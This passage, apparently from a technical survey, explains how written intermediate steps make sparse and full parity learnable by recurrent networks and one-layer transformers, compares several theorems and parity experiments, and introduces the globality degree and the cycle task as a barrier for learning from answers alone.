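where $e_{z_t}$ encodes the current token and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes only $W$. The input matrix $A$, the output weights and the starting state keep their random initial values. Each update uses one example, and the loss covers the steps and the answer but not the input bits.

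The proof measures the difficulty of a step by the number of tokens it depends on and the degree of the polynomial needed to compute it from a weighted sum of those tokens. The theorem's bound on the amount of training is polynomial in the sequence length but exponential in both of these quantities. For the parity of two bits, both quantities are 2, however long the input is. If $s$ is the number of ones among the two bits, the polynomial $2s^2 - 4s + 1$ equals $1$ when the bits agree and $-1$ when they differ. A polynomial that computes the parity of $n/2$ bits directly must change sign $n/2$ times as the number of ones rises, so its degree is at least $n/2$ and the bound becomes exponential in $n$.

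For any target error $\epsilon$, a wide enough network trained for a number of updates polynomial in $n$ and $1/\epsilon$ is guaranteed to have an error below $\epsilon$, averaged over the networks that training passes through. The guarantee also holds at test time, when the network reads its own steps, because the total error is at most the sum of the error rates under teacher forcing. The polynomial has a high degree, so it is a poor guide to how many updates a real run needs.

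The proof relies on the network being so wide that its weights hardly move. For such small movements, the output is nearly a linear function of the change in the weights:

$$f_W(z) \approx f_{W_0}(z) + \langle \nabla f_{W_0}(z),\, W - W_0 \rangle,$$

where $W_0$ is the starting matrix. The gradients at $W_0$ then act as a fixed set of random features of the input, and training only chooses how to weight them, as in linear regression. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. A function of two tokens is easy to fit with these features, and a parity of many bits is not.

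Ordinary networks do not train in this regime. The proof requires, among other conditions, a width above roughly the 4.5th power of the number of updates, which for 1,000 updates means more than 30 trillion hidden units. Wen and colleagues point out that the transformers they analyse instead learn new features, because their attention finds the secret positions. The recurrent result shows that intermediate steps can make an unlearnable task learnable, but it probably doesn't describe how a practical network learns it.

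Wies and colleagues extend their positive result to full gradient descent with small errors in the gradients, the kind of training their lower bound covers. They also check that the network's gradients are small enough for the lower bound to apply. The two halves of the theorem therefore differ only in whether the training data include the intermediate steps.

Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time by writing the function as a circuit of simple logic gates and making each gate's output a step. Every gate reads a constant number of earlier values, so the same proof applies. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned from answers alone by any polynomial-time algorithm. This is a stronger result than the one for noiseless parity, which Gaussian elimination learns easily without steps. However,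 the number of steps can be as large as the circuit, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of steps could ever give a similar advantage.

### How a one-layer transformer learns running parities

Wen and colleagues construct explicit weights to prove that a small transformer can represent parity without intermediate steps. At the last position, attention gives a weight of about $1/k$ to each of the $k$ secret bits and almost none to the others, so its output is the fraction of secret bits that are 1. A feedforward network with a number of neurons proportional to $k$ then converts this fraction into a parity, using a zigzag function that turns at every possible count. Training would have to find the attention weights and the feedforward network together. If attention misses even one secret bit, its output is uncorrelated with the answer, whatever the feedforward network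 does.

When the intermediate steps are running parities, each position needs to attend to only one secret bit, because it already holds the running parity. Wen and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that a one-layer transformer can learn this in three updates, each on a fresh batch of examples.

The model is simpler than a standard transformer. It has no layer normalization, and a single matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices. Each combination of position and bit value has its own random vector, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The feedforward network takes both the vector at its own position and the output of attention as input. Training does not change the random vectors or the feedforward network's output weights.

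The model also starts from special weights. Initially, attention is uniform and the feedforward network doesn't use attention's output. The feedforward network's other weights are random combinations of the vectors for the positions where the steps will appear. Each pair of position and running parity value therefore activates its own random half of the neurons, so the network acts as a separate linear function for each pair. This lets the model treat a running parity of 0 differently from a running parity of 1, which is the split that made the second bit stand out in the table.

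The first update changes the feedforward weights. For each step and each value of the running parity, the gradient sums the sign of the next token over all examples in which a given earlier bit has a given value. With a batch of 1,600 examples, this sum has a magnitude of about 400 for the secret bit of that step. For any other bit, it only fluctuates by about 20 due to chance. The feedforward network therefore starts to respond to the secret positions. Attention does not change yet because the network did not yet use its output, so changing the attention pattern would not have changed the loss.

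The second update moves attention to the secret bit. The feedforward network now responds to that bit, so attending to it more strongly lowers the loss, and the gradient is largest there. The learning rate is high enough for this one update to put nearly all the attention on the bit. In the theorem, every attention weight ends up within $1/n^8$ of either 1 or 0.

The third update fits the output. The feedforward network now receives the running parity and one input bit. The next token equals the bit if the running parity is 0 and the opposite of the bit if it is 1. Each case is a linear function of the bit, so one update is enough.

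After these updates, the model predicts every step correctly on every input, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the randomness of the procedure. Training needs about $n$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The batch must be at least that large because all the steps share the same neurons, so noise from the other steps accumulates in each neuron's gradient. Small overlaps between the nearly perpendicular vectors add more noise. The result holds even if the number of bits per weight grows only like $\log n$.

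The logarithmic factors are very large. The proof uses batches proportional to $n \log^{20}(n/\delta)$, and for 64 bits $\log^{20} n$ alone is over two trillion. The number of secret bits must also lie between $n/\log^5(n/\delta)$ and $n/\log^4(n/\delta)$. The upper limit keeps the model small enough for the paper's memory-based lower bound to apply. With natural logarithms, this whole range is below one secret bit for any input between 10 and 5,000 bits long. So the theorem describes how training requirements grow on extremely long inputs, and only experiments can show whether the same mechanism operates at ordinary lengths.

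### Sparse attention in trained models

There is some evidence that a standard transformer learns the attention pattern the theorem predicts, even without the special starting weights. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head and trainable position vectors on 40-bit inputs with 20 secret bits. When the model wrote out its steps, each position attended mainly to the secret bit it needed next.

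This is due to a property they call sparse sequential dependence, which means that each token depends on only a few earlier ones. To measure how closely attention follows such a pattern, they divide the entropy of the attention weights at a position by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if it is uniform.

Sparse attention also appeared when transformers learned parity without steps. In the run on 50,000 repeated examples, attention entropy fell steadily while the loss was still flat, and accuracy jumped once all the heads had become sparse. In the failed run on 1,000,000 examples, the entropy stayed high. This fits the idea that training has to find sparse attention with or without steps, and that steps let it do so sooner. It doesn't prove that sparsity causes the success, since a model that ignores the irrelevant bits will tend to have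 sparse attention anyway.

The evidence from natural language is weaker. Wen and colleagues ran Qwen2-7B, a pretrained language model, on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Entropy was lower when the text included a worked solution than when the answer followed the question directly. But they took the lowest entropy over all positions in the text, and a worked solution adds positions, so some of the drop would occur in any longer text. Comparing models on identical text avoids this problem. Qwen2-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematics, had lower entropy than Qwen2-7B on the same worked solutions. That further training included worked steps, but it also differed from the original training in other ways.

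### A tree of two-bit parities

Kim and Suzuki use the same kind of tree as Wies and colleagues, but with a transformer. If 8 of 16 bits are secret, tokens 17 to 20 are the parities of four pairs of secret bits, tokens 21 and 22 combine those four results in pairs, and token 23 is the answer. The two tokens that a step combines are its children. When the number of secret bits $k$ is a power of two, there are $k-1$ steps.

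The transformer has one layer and one head, and its attention depends only on positions. To compute token $m$, it takes a weighted average of all the earlier tokens and applies a fixed function $\phi$:

$$\hat{x}_m = \phi(z_m), \qquad z_m = \sum_{j<m} \sigma_j x_j, \qquad \sigma_j = \frac{e^{w_{j,m}}}{\sum_{i<m} e^{w_{i,m}}}.$$

The function satisfies $\phi(0) = -1$ and $\phi(1) = \phi(-1) = 1$. If attention is split equally between two tokens, their average is $0$ when they differ and $\pm 1$ when they agree, so applying $\phi$ to the average gives their product. The parity of two bits is therefore built into the network. Training only has to adjust the scores $w_{j,m}$ so that each step attends to the right two tokens.

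Training starts with all the scores at zero, so attention is uniform. Kim and Suzuki then calculate the gradient directly. Its main part contains averages, over the $N$ training examples, of the product $x_m x_i x_j$ for pairs of earlier tokens $i$ and $j$. If $i$ and $j$ are the two children of $m$, this product is 1 in every example. For any other pair of different tokens, it averages close to zero, with a typical chance deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $N$ at least of order $n^{2+\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon > 0$, this gives

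$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{j,m}} = -\frac{2c}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathbf{1}[j \text{ is a child of } m] + O\big(n^{-2-\epsilon/8}\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the shape of $\phi$ near zero.

Both factors of $1/(m-1)$ come from the uniform attention at the start, when token $j$ and the other child it must combine with each get only that share. For 32 secret bits out of 64, $(m-1)^2$ is between 4,096 and 8,836. The useful part of the gradient is therefore small but measurable, while in the corresponding problem without steps it was less than a billionth of the size of the model's derivatives.

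One update is then enough (their Theorem 5). A learning rate of about $n^{2+\epsilon/16}$ raises the scores of the two children to order $n^{\epsilon/16}$ and leaves the others near zero. Because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, nearly all the attention goes to the two children, in almost equal shares. The model learns all $k-1$ steps in the same update, since teacher forcing gives each step correct children from the start. When the model later reads its own steps, small errors do not build up, because $\phi$ is flat at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ and turns a small input error into a much smaller output error.

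The result that a single update suffices is also asymptotic. With $\epsilon = 1$ and 64 bits, $n^{\epsilon/16}$ is only about 1.3, so much of the attention would remain on irrelevant tokens unless the constant multiplying this term were large. In their experiments, Kim and Suzuki used smaller learning rates and tracked training over 350 updates.

### When the model reads its own steps during training

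Without teacher forcing, the model has to learn from the steps it generates itself. At the start, uniform attention gives an average close to zero, so every step comes out close to $-1$ regardless of the input. The second level of the tree cannot learn anything until the first level works. Until then, the first level's errors carry into later steps and can outweigh the useful part of the gradient.

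Kim and Suzuki's Theorem 7 shows that training can still succeed after three changes to the procedure. The first restricts each step to tokens from lower levels of the tree, so an error passes through at most $\log_2 k$ levels instead of $k-1$ steps.

The second change is a filter that uses extra unlabeled random inputs. If any step on the previous level gives nearly $-1$ on all of these inputs, that step cannot be computing a parity, and the filter sets everything that depends on that level to zero. Later steps then have no influence on the scores until the level below them is working. Kim and Suzuki compare this to the self-consistency checks used with large language models, but the filter is a narrower test because it detects only steps whose output is constant and would miss one that varied with the input but was wrong.

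Finally, the procedure rounds every score to the nearest whole number after each update, which removes small changes to scores that should have stayed the same.

With these changes, the model learns one level of the tree with each update. Learning the parity of $k$ secret bits therefore takes $\log_2 k$ updates, or five for 32 bits. The number of labelled examples is again of order $n^{2+\epsilon}$, and any polynomial number of unlabelled inputs is enough for the filter. The final error is exponentially small in a power of $n$.

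Training without teacher forcing still requires just as many labelled steps, because the loss compares every step the model generates with the correct one. The only difference is that the model's input contains its own earlier steps instead of the correct ones. The theorem covers how the model copes with its own errors, but not whether it can learn a useful chain of thought from final answers alone.

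### How the guarantees compare

| | Wies and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Kim and Suzuki, correct steps as input | Kim and Suzuki, own steps as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Very wide recurrent network | One-layer transformer | One-layer transformer | One-layer transformer with filter and rounding |
| Steps | Tree of pairs | Running parities | Tree of pairs | Tree of pairs |
| Starting weights | Random | Uniform attention, specially built feedforward weights | Uniform attention | Uniform attention |
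| What training changes | Recurrent matrix | Attention and feedforward input weights | Attention scores | Attention scores |
| Secret bits | $n/2$ | $n/\log^5 (n/\delta)$ to $n/\log^4 (n/\delta)$ | Any power of 2 | Any power of 2 |
| Labelled examples | Polynomial in $n$ | About $n$, up to log factors | $n^{2+\epsilon}$ | $n^{2+\epsilon}$ |
| Updates | One per example | 3 | 1 | $\log_2 k$ |

The numbers of updates are not directly comparable, because Wies and colleagues use one example per update, while Kim and Suzuki's single update averages over more than $n^2$ examples. Both transformer results also depend on learning rates chosen for the problem, so the low update counts partly reflect what the researchers could work out in advance.

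The designs differ in how much of the task they leave to training. Kim and Suzuki's network already computes two-bit parities and only has to find the right positions. The transformer in *Learning through Internalization* has even more built in, with an activation function that outputs 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones. Wen and colleagues' model learns how to combine the two bits, although its starting weights make this easy. Standard transformers also learn parity from written steps, which is good evidence that these aids are mainly there to make the proofs possible.

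Of these results, Wen and colleagues' lower bound for learning without steps is the most directly comparable to its counterpart with steps, because both theorems count the examples needed by the same kind of memory-limited transformer. That number is exponential in $k$ without steps and roughly $n$ with them.

Kim and Suzuki prove that their method with intermediate steps works with about $n^2$ examples or more. Their lower bound for training without steps applies only from about $n^{11}$ examples, so they do not prove that such training fails between those sizes.

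Their requirement of slightly more than $n^2$ examples is probably also higher than necessary. The proof adds up the chance correlations as if they all pointed in the same direction, but in a random sample they would largely cancel. If they do, closer to $n$ examples might be enough. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also requires slightly more than $n^2$ examples at each stage of a procedure that trains a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers while removing the written steps.

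*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* gives a much more favourable learning bound for full parity with intermediate steps than without them. The paper contrasts this result with Hahn and Rofin's work, which did not prove that steps make learning easier.

These constructions also assume that every example combines the secret bits in the same order. If each example used a fresh random order for 32 secret bits, the first step would match any given secret bit only about 52% of the time. The correlation would fall from 1 to $1/32$, and detecting it would take roughly a thousand times as many examples. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies a less extreme case, in which several sources write parity chains in different orders. It gives an algorithm whose sample complexity is close to the information-theoretic limit for such data.

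## How large is the saving in parity experiments?

The constants and logarithmic factors in the theorems are too large for the theorems to predict how much intermediate steps save on an input of 20 or 100 bits. In experiments at these lengths, steps greatly reduce the amount of training needed, by up to 200-fold in one case where models learned both with and without them. The experiments give much weaker evidence that steps reduce the number of different examples a model needs.

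### Training on fresh examples

Wen and colleagues trained transformers built like GPT-2 on parities of 1 to 4 secret bits out of 30. The models had 1 to 4 layers and 1 to 4 attention heads per layer. Each update used a new batch of 512 examples, and each run used at most 10 million examples, or about 19,500 updates. There are about a billion possible 30-bit inputs, so very few examples repeated. For each architecture, they kept the best result from three learning rates.

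Without steps, the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy grew exponentially with the number of secret bits, whatever the number of layers and heads. It grew far more slowly with steps. The two formats are identical for one secret bit, because the first running parity is already the answer, so a real gap can appear only with two or more secret bits.

Four points are weak evidence for an exponential curve. The number of candidate subsets also rises steeply over this range, from 30 to 435, 4,060 and 27,405, so the measurements are compatible with both the statistical query estimate of about $n^k$ and the memory-based lower bound of $2^{\Omega(k)}$. The memory-based bound doesn't cover models this large.

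The researchers tested a transformer with one layer and one head on 100-bit inputs. Without intermediate steps, it exceeded the budget once there were 4 secret bits. It learned every problem they tried with steps, from 20 to 100 secret bits, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of secret bits.

The number of possible subsets peaks at about $10^{29}$ for 50 secret bits, then falls to one at 100. The amount of training needed with written steps kept rising past 50 bits, so it seems to depend on how many steps the model has to learn, not on how many subsets it would otherwise have to search. The problem with 100 secret bits is full parity, and one layer with one head was enough to learn it from written steps.

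Training without steps had already failed at 4 secret bits, and the runs with steps started at 20, so these 100-bit runs don't give a ratio between the two kinds of training.

### What the number of layers and heads changes

None of the 16 combinations of layers and heads removed the exponential growth, so a few extra layers can't replace intermediate steps. But the range of sizes was narrow. Going from one layer to four raises the parameter count from about 6.5 million to 26 million, and adding heads doesn't raise it, because the heads divide up the same 720 dimensions. The researchers never varied that width, although Edelman and colleagues had shown that greater width can partly replace data. A much wider model might therefore need fewer examples when trained without steps.

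In a later experiment on 20-bit inputs, also without intermediate steps, extra heads helped more than extra layers. Extra layers add parameters but extra heads do not, so the gain probably came from having more separate attention patterns. Several heads could help a model find six secret bits at once, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Training repeatedly on the same examples

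The 20-bit experiments compare fresh and repeated data. In the table, "examples processed" counts an example again every time the model trains on it.

| Secret bits | Steps | Different examples | Passes | Examples processed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 10,000 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10 million | Most architectures reach 100% |
| 6 | No | 50,000 | About 200 | About 10 million | Four-layer model reaches 100% |
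| 6 | No | 1,000,000 | About 10 | About 10 million | Four-layer model fails |
| 6 | Yes | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 100% |
| 12 | No | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | Every architecture fails |
| 12 | No | 100,000 | 100 | 10 million | Every architecture fails |
| 12 | No | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 million | Every architecture fails |
| 12 | Yes | 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | About 60,000 | 1 | About 60,000 | 100% |

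With 6 secret bits and no intermediate steps, the four-layer model failed when trained on 1,000,000 examples but not on 50,000, although training used about the same amount of computation in both cases. The smaller set cannot have contained more information about the secret bits. A million random draws cover about 61% of all possible 20-bit inputs, so the failed model had trained on most of the function's truth table. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller models when they compared training sets of 5,000 to 1,000,000 examples and kept the number of updates fixed.

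Without steps, training on fresh examples did not solve the 6-bit problem at all, but training repeatedly on the same 10,000 examples did. The exponential curves for 30-bit inputs, which come from fresh data, are therefore good evidence of how much training the task requires, but they can greatly overstate how many different examples it requires.

The size of the saving also depends on the unit. With 6 secret bits, the loss covers six tokens per example with steps and one without, so the 200-fold saving in passes falls to about 33-fold when counted in tokens that the loss covers. Counting all tokens makes little difference, because an example has 27 with steps and 22 without. If labelling each step takes as much work as labelling an answer, the 33-fold figure is the better guide to the amount of supervision the model received.

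The 12-bit problem gives a stronger result because no model learned it without steps. The researchers tried 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 layers, each with the same choices for the number of heads, and three learning rates. With steps, a model needed to process about 60,000 examples, whether these were all new or came from six passes over 10,000. The saving in examples processed is at least about 170-fold, and could be far larger, since the runs without steps stopped at 10 million.

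It is not clear why 12 secret bits were so much harder than 6. There are only about three times as many subsets of 12 bits (125,970) as of 6 bits (38,760), so if that count were all that mattered, at least some of the architectures might have succeeded. The parity of 12 bits is also twice as sensitive to changes in the input, which may have made the solution harder to reach. Longer runs would help determine whether there is a real barrier or the original runs were slightly too short.

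An ideal learner would save only nine examples by using the steps here. Without steps, after 27 random examples there is only about one chance in a thousand that any wrong subset of 12 bits still fits. With steps, a learner that knows the format has to rule out 19 wrong positions at each of 12 steps, and 18 examples give the same confidence. The steps helped gradient descent far more. No model had learned the problem without them after 10 million examples, but with them it took 60,000, which is still several thousand times as many as the ideal learner needs.

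It is still unclear why repetition helps without intermediate steps. One possibility is that chance correlations in a small training set give gradient descent a consistent direction out of its nearly flat starting region, even if that direction doesn't point to the secret bits. These correlations are typically around 0.01 for 10,000 examples and 0.001 for a million. Kim and Suzuki's lower bound could not rule out that they help the learner. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

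### Attention during training

In a four-layer model learning 3 secret bits out of 30, accuracy jumped when attention became sparse, as it did in the successful run on repeated data. This happened both with and without intermediate steps, but the steps made it happen sooner.

Attention does not have to become sparse in every layer, however. Wen and colleagues also examined a two-layer, two-head model that had learned parity with intermediate steps. In the first layer, at least one head attended to each secret bit, but attention in the second layer was almost uniform. They suggest that the first layer had already collected enough information and that the residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged, passed this information on. Sparse attention may be necessary somewhere in the model, but averaging over all layers could easily hide it.

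### A baseline with a fixed amount of training

The October 2026 experiments by Altabaa and colleagues show how much results without intermediate steps depend on the training set-up. They can't measure a saving, because they include no models trained from scratch with steps. All the models had four layers, a width of 256, four heads and rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating the query and key vectors.

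The researchers used inputs of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 bits, with training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples and five runs for each combination. Each run consisted of 2,048 updates on batches of 256 examples, or 524,288 examples in total. This amounts to 2,048 passes over the smallest training set and 8 over the largest. The learning rate was the same for every task.

A task counted as learned if at least one run, with a training set of any size, reached the required accuracy at the longest input length. Parity of two or three secret bits therefore counted as learned, even though nearly all runs on longer inputs failed.

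The runs in the 2026 experiments were short, so some of the failures may come from too little training or an unsuitable learning rate. Wen and colleagues' one-layer model could learn parity with up to 3 secret bits out of 100 without steps, but it had a training budget 19 times larger and used the best of three learning rates.

Another of their experiments suggests that long inputs mainly make the secret bits harder to find. The models trained on inputs of 8 to 32 bits, with the secret positions always among the first 20. With a suitable position encoding, at least one model that had learned a two-bit parity still computed it accurately on 256-bit inputs, so extra bits need not cause trouble once a model has found the secret positions. Training on short inputs first may be another way to make the search easier, without written steps.

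Full parity involves no search for secret positions, but the models did much worse on it. With the largest training set, they could not fit even 8-bit inputs, although each possible string appeared about 2,048 times during training. The one-layer model trained with steps, by contrast, learned full parity on 100 bits. The two experiments also differ in width, position encoding, learning rate and length of training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the steps. *Ceiling of a Task* gives more direct evidence that steps help with full parity, because it tests models with and without them.

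### When labelled steps are not enough

Kim and Suzuki held the number of examples fixed and changed how the model used the steps. They trained the one-layer transformer from their theorems on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits, with a secret subset of 8, 16 or 32 bits. The steps were the same tree of two-bit parities, and each update used the whole training set.

| Earlier steps in the model's input | What the loss covers | 8 secret bits | 16 secret bits | 32 secret bits |
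|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Final answer only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The model's own | Every step | Learns | Fails | Fails |
| The model's own, with a filter | Every step | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| The correct steps (teacher forcing) | Every step | Learns | Learns | Learns |

The models in the second row had a correct label for every step and as many examples as the models that succeeded, yet they solved only the smallest problem. With 32 secret bits, the loss on the steps fell considerably and then became unstable, while the final answers were never more accurate than guessing. The tree has two intermediate levels for 8 secret bits and four for 32, so errors have more opportunity to accumulate in the larger problem.

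With teacher forcing, the loss on the steps fell steadily to almost zero after an initial delay. The loss on the final answer changed little for most of the run, then dropped quickly once the loss on the steps was almost zero. With the filter, the loss fell in stages, dropping sharply each time one level began to work and the model could start learning the next.

The experiment used a simpler filter than the theorem, checking whether any attention weight was above 0.4 instead of testing the model's outputs on extra unlabelled inputs. A step that works correctly gives a weight of about 0.5 to each of its two children, so this threshold detects whether attention has settled on a pair of tokens. Kim and Suzuki also left out the rounding of weights that their proof relies on, and they stabilized training by adding a small part of the gradient from the final answer. The filtered model's success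 supports the idea of learning one level at a time, but it doesn't directly test the theorem's procedure.

The model trained without labelled steps failed on all three problems, which were probably well out of reach for this kind of training. Even with 8 secret bits there are about 4.4 billion possible subsets, and 350 passes over the training set process only 35 million examples. Kim and Suzuki also gave this model a learning rate 100 times lower than the others to keep it stable. The experiment therefore can't show the point at which steps become necessary. It also doesn't show how few examples would have been enough with steps, because every model trained on the same 100,000.

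## What is the globality barrier?

The lower bounds for subset parity depend on the learner not knowing which of many possible subsets is the secret one. Graph connectivity has no such secret because its rule never changes, but transformers trained on answers alone have trouble with it too. Abbe and colleagues introduced the globality degree to explain both failures. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together carry a useful amount of information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each token occurs. The globality barrier is the claim that a transformer cannot efficiently learn a task from answers alone if this number grows with the length of the input.

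### Why a single task needs its own measure

Older measures of difficulty mostly describe a class of functions. The statistical dimension, for example, is roughly the number of functions in the class that are nearly uncorrelated with each other, and it underlies the estimate of about $n^k$ queries for subset parity. By this measure, a class with only one function is trivial to learn, because the learner can output that function. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes a related limitation, which is that most hardness results show only that the worst function in a class is hard to learn and leave open how hard any particular function is.

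Symmetry solves this problem for subset parity. Independent random bits have the same distribution in any order, so if the distribution of a network's starting weights is also symmetric across positions, the parity of the first 32 bits is on average exactly as hard to learn as the parity of any other 32. A lower bound for the class then applies to every function in it.

A list of edges has no useful symmetry of this kind. If the list is in random order, moving whole edges around doesn't change the graph or the answer, so it produces no new functions that could confuse the learner. Most other rearrangements mix up the endpoints, so the result is no longer a list of edges from the same kind of graph. Abbe and colleagues therefore wanted a measure they could compute for a single distribution of inputs and answers, without first finding a class of similar tasks.

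### The cycle task

Their test case is the cycle task, which again asks whether a path connects two vertices of a graph. For a given $n$, every graph has $2n$ vertices. In half of the examples, the graph is two separate cycles of length $n$, with one queried vertex in each. In the other half, it is a single cycle of length $2n$, and the queried vertices are $n$ steps apart.

With $n = 3$, two possible examples are:

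| Graph | Edges | Queried vertices | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cycles | a→b, b→c, c→a, d→e, e→f, f→d | a and d | Not connected |
| One cycle | a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e, e→f, f→a | a and d | Connected |

The two graphs differ only in the edges that leave c and f. Both have six edges, every vertex has one incoming and one outgoing edge, and each name occurs equally often, so counting edges or names can't distinguish the two answers. In a random graph, by contrast, some vertices have no outgoing edge and can't reach any other, so a model can answer many questions without following a path.

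The cycle task also keeps every example equally difficult. A connecting path always has $n$ edges, so larger graphs require longer chains of inference. Random graphs don't scale this way, because most paths are short when there are many edges, and most vertices aren't connected when there are few.

### The definition

The globality degree uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation $A$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$:

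$$I(A; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $A$ is known. The mutual information is 0 if $A$ and $Y$ are independent, and 1 if $A$ determines the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. An observation that raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to 51% typically provides about 0.0003 bits. Mutual information detects every kind of dependence, including kinds that a linear correlation misses.

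The learner also gets the token histogram, which doesn't count toward the number of tokens it needs. The histogram is the number of times each token occurs. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it is three 0s and two 1s. Abbe and colleagues include it because a transformer without position vectors can't tell different orders of the same tokens apart, so its output can depend only on the counts. The same is nearly true of a transformer whose position vectors start out very small, so counting is easy for it, even when the count involves every token.

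For a distribution $D$ of inputs $X$ with $n$ tokens and answers $Y$, the globality degree is the smallest $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ positions satisfies

$$I\big(X[S], \hat{P}_X;\, Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

for a constant $c$. $X[S]$ stands for the tokens at those positions, and $\hat{P}_X$ for the histogram. The positions in $S$ have to be the same for every input. A learner can't, for instance, read one edge and then decide where to look next.

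The threshold $n^{-c}$ corresponds to weak learning, which means doing better than guessing by at least an inverse-polynomial margin. The threshold is meaningful only for a family of tasks with growing $n$, because at any single input length every positive number exceeds $n^{-c}$ for a large enough $c$. The useful distinction is therefore between tasks whose globality stays constant as $n$ grows and tasks whose globality increases with $n$.

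A task can have low globality even when its answer depends on many tokens, as *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) points out in extending the measure to images. For example, the majority of 101 random bits depends on all of them, but any single bit agrees with the majority about 54% of the time. A model can start learning from one bit and improve from there.

Abbe and colleagues also relate the measure to circuits. When the tokens are bits and the histogram is left out, constant globality is equivalent to some correlation with a function in $NC^0$, the class of functions whose outputs each depend on a constant number of input bits. $NC^0$ is far smaller than $TC^0$, the usual upper limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. According to their theory, a transformer can therefore represent many functions that it will not learn.

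### Parity and the cycle task as worked cases

According to Abbe and colleagues, subset parity with $k$ secret bits has globality $k$ for $k$ up to $n/2$, because any $k-1$ bits are independent of the answer. For larger $k$, $n-k$ positions are enough, because the histogram gives the parity of all $n$ bits, and combining this with the $n-k$ bits outside the secret subset gives the answer. For full parity, the histogram alone is enough, so the globality is 0.

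The figure of $k$ is not quite exact, because the histogram provides slightly more information than this. Suppose that 32 of 64 bits are secret, and that a learner knows 31 of them and the total number of ones. It can work out how many ones are among the remaining 33 bits. If there are 20, the last secret bit is a one with probability 20/33. Over all inputs, guessing the more likely value gives the correct parity about 57% of the time. This advantage over chance shrinks rapidly as more secret bits are missing, so the exact globality is lower than $k$ only by a constant. It still grows with $k$, and that growth is what matters for the barrier.

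The cycle task has globality at least $n$ because any $n-1$ edges are equally likely under either answer. We can prove this by pairing each edge with the edge that lies the same number of steps after the other queried vertex. In the table, a→b goes with d→e, b→c goes with e→f, and the edges that leave c and f go together. There are $n$ pairs, so any set of $n-1$ edges contains neither edge of at least one pair. Exchanging the endpoints of the two edges in that pair turns one cycle into two, or two into one. The queried vertices remain valid for the new graph, and none of the $n-1$ known edges changes.

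Even knowing $n$ edges rarely reveals whether the graph has one cycle or two. Abbe and colleagues consider two patterns that would. If the known edges form a complete cycle, there must be two cycles, and if they form an unbroken path of $n$ edges, there must be one. In a two-cycle graph, a fixed set of $n$ places in the list holds a complete cycle with probability $2/\binom{2n}{n}$. In a one-cycle graph, it holds an unbroken path with probability $2n/\binom{2n}{n}$. For $n = 7$, these probabilities are 2 in 3,432 and 14 in 3,432.

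Other patterns also carry information. With $n = 3$, three edges that share no vertices can only come from a single cycle. But by the pairing argument, a set of $n$ edges can carry information only if it contains exactly one edge from each pair. Of the $\binom{2n}{n}$ sets, $2^n$ meet this condition. For $n = 7$ that is 128 in 3,432, or 3.7%, and the share falls by nearly half each time $n$ increases by one. Any $n$ edges therefore carry exponentially little information, as Abbe and colleagues conclude, and the globality is greater than $n$.

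*Chain-of-Sketch* estimates that in one of its visual cycle tasks, a model needs on average at least 70% of the image patches to get even minimal information about the answer. By comparison, it estimates that 10% of the patches are enough for weak learning on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs used for image recognition.

### The conjecture and its conditions

Abbe and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 1) that a regular transformer can efficiently weakly learn a task if and only if the task has constant globality. The "only if" direction is the globality barrier. The "if" direction means that constant globality is enough for a transformer to start learning efficiently.

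A regular transformer has a number of weights polynomial in $n$. Its weights and position vectors start as independent Gaussian random numbers. Its attention is bidirectional, so every position can attend to every other. "Efficiently" means with polynomial resources.

In addition, no single input may have an inverse-polynomial probability, since a model could then beat guessing by memorising that input. The variation in the inputs must not be concentrated in a few components, as it would be if the bits came in a few long blocks, each repeating a single value. For the positive direction, the number of different tokens must stay fixed as the input grows.

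The conditions on the transformer exclude models with built-in information about which input positions matter. Abbe and colleagues expect a regular transformer to fail on the parity of $\log n$ secret bits. They add that if the position vectors marked those bits and blanked out the rest, a transformer could probably learn the task. Causal masking, which restricts each position to the tokens before it, may also help, because the first few positions then depend only on the first few tokens. Language models normally use causal masking, so the conjecture in its strict form doesn't cover them.

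*Chain-of-Sketch* proposes, without proof, a more quantitative version in which the complexity of learning grows like $n^{k^*}/\alpha$, where $k^*$ is the globality degree and $\alpha$ is the amount of information in those $k^*$ tokens. For subset parity, this resembles the statistical query count of about $n^k$.

### A proof for three cycles

Abbe and colleagues prove the negative direction for one variant of the cycle task (Theorem 1). The graph is a single cycle of length $3n$ with probability 2/3, and otherwise three cycles of length $n$. Three marked vertices, $a_0$, $b_0$ and $c_0$, lie $n$ steps apart in the single cycle, or one in each of the three shorter cycles. Every other vertex's name combines a random letter with its distance from the preceding marked vertex, as in $b_5$. The input lists the edges in order of distance, three at a time.

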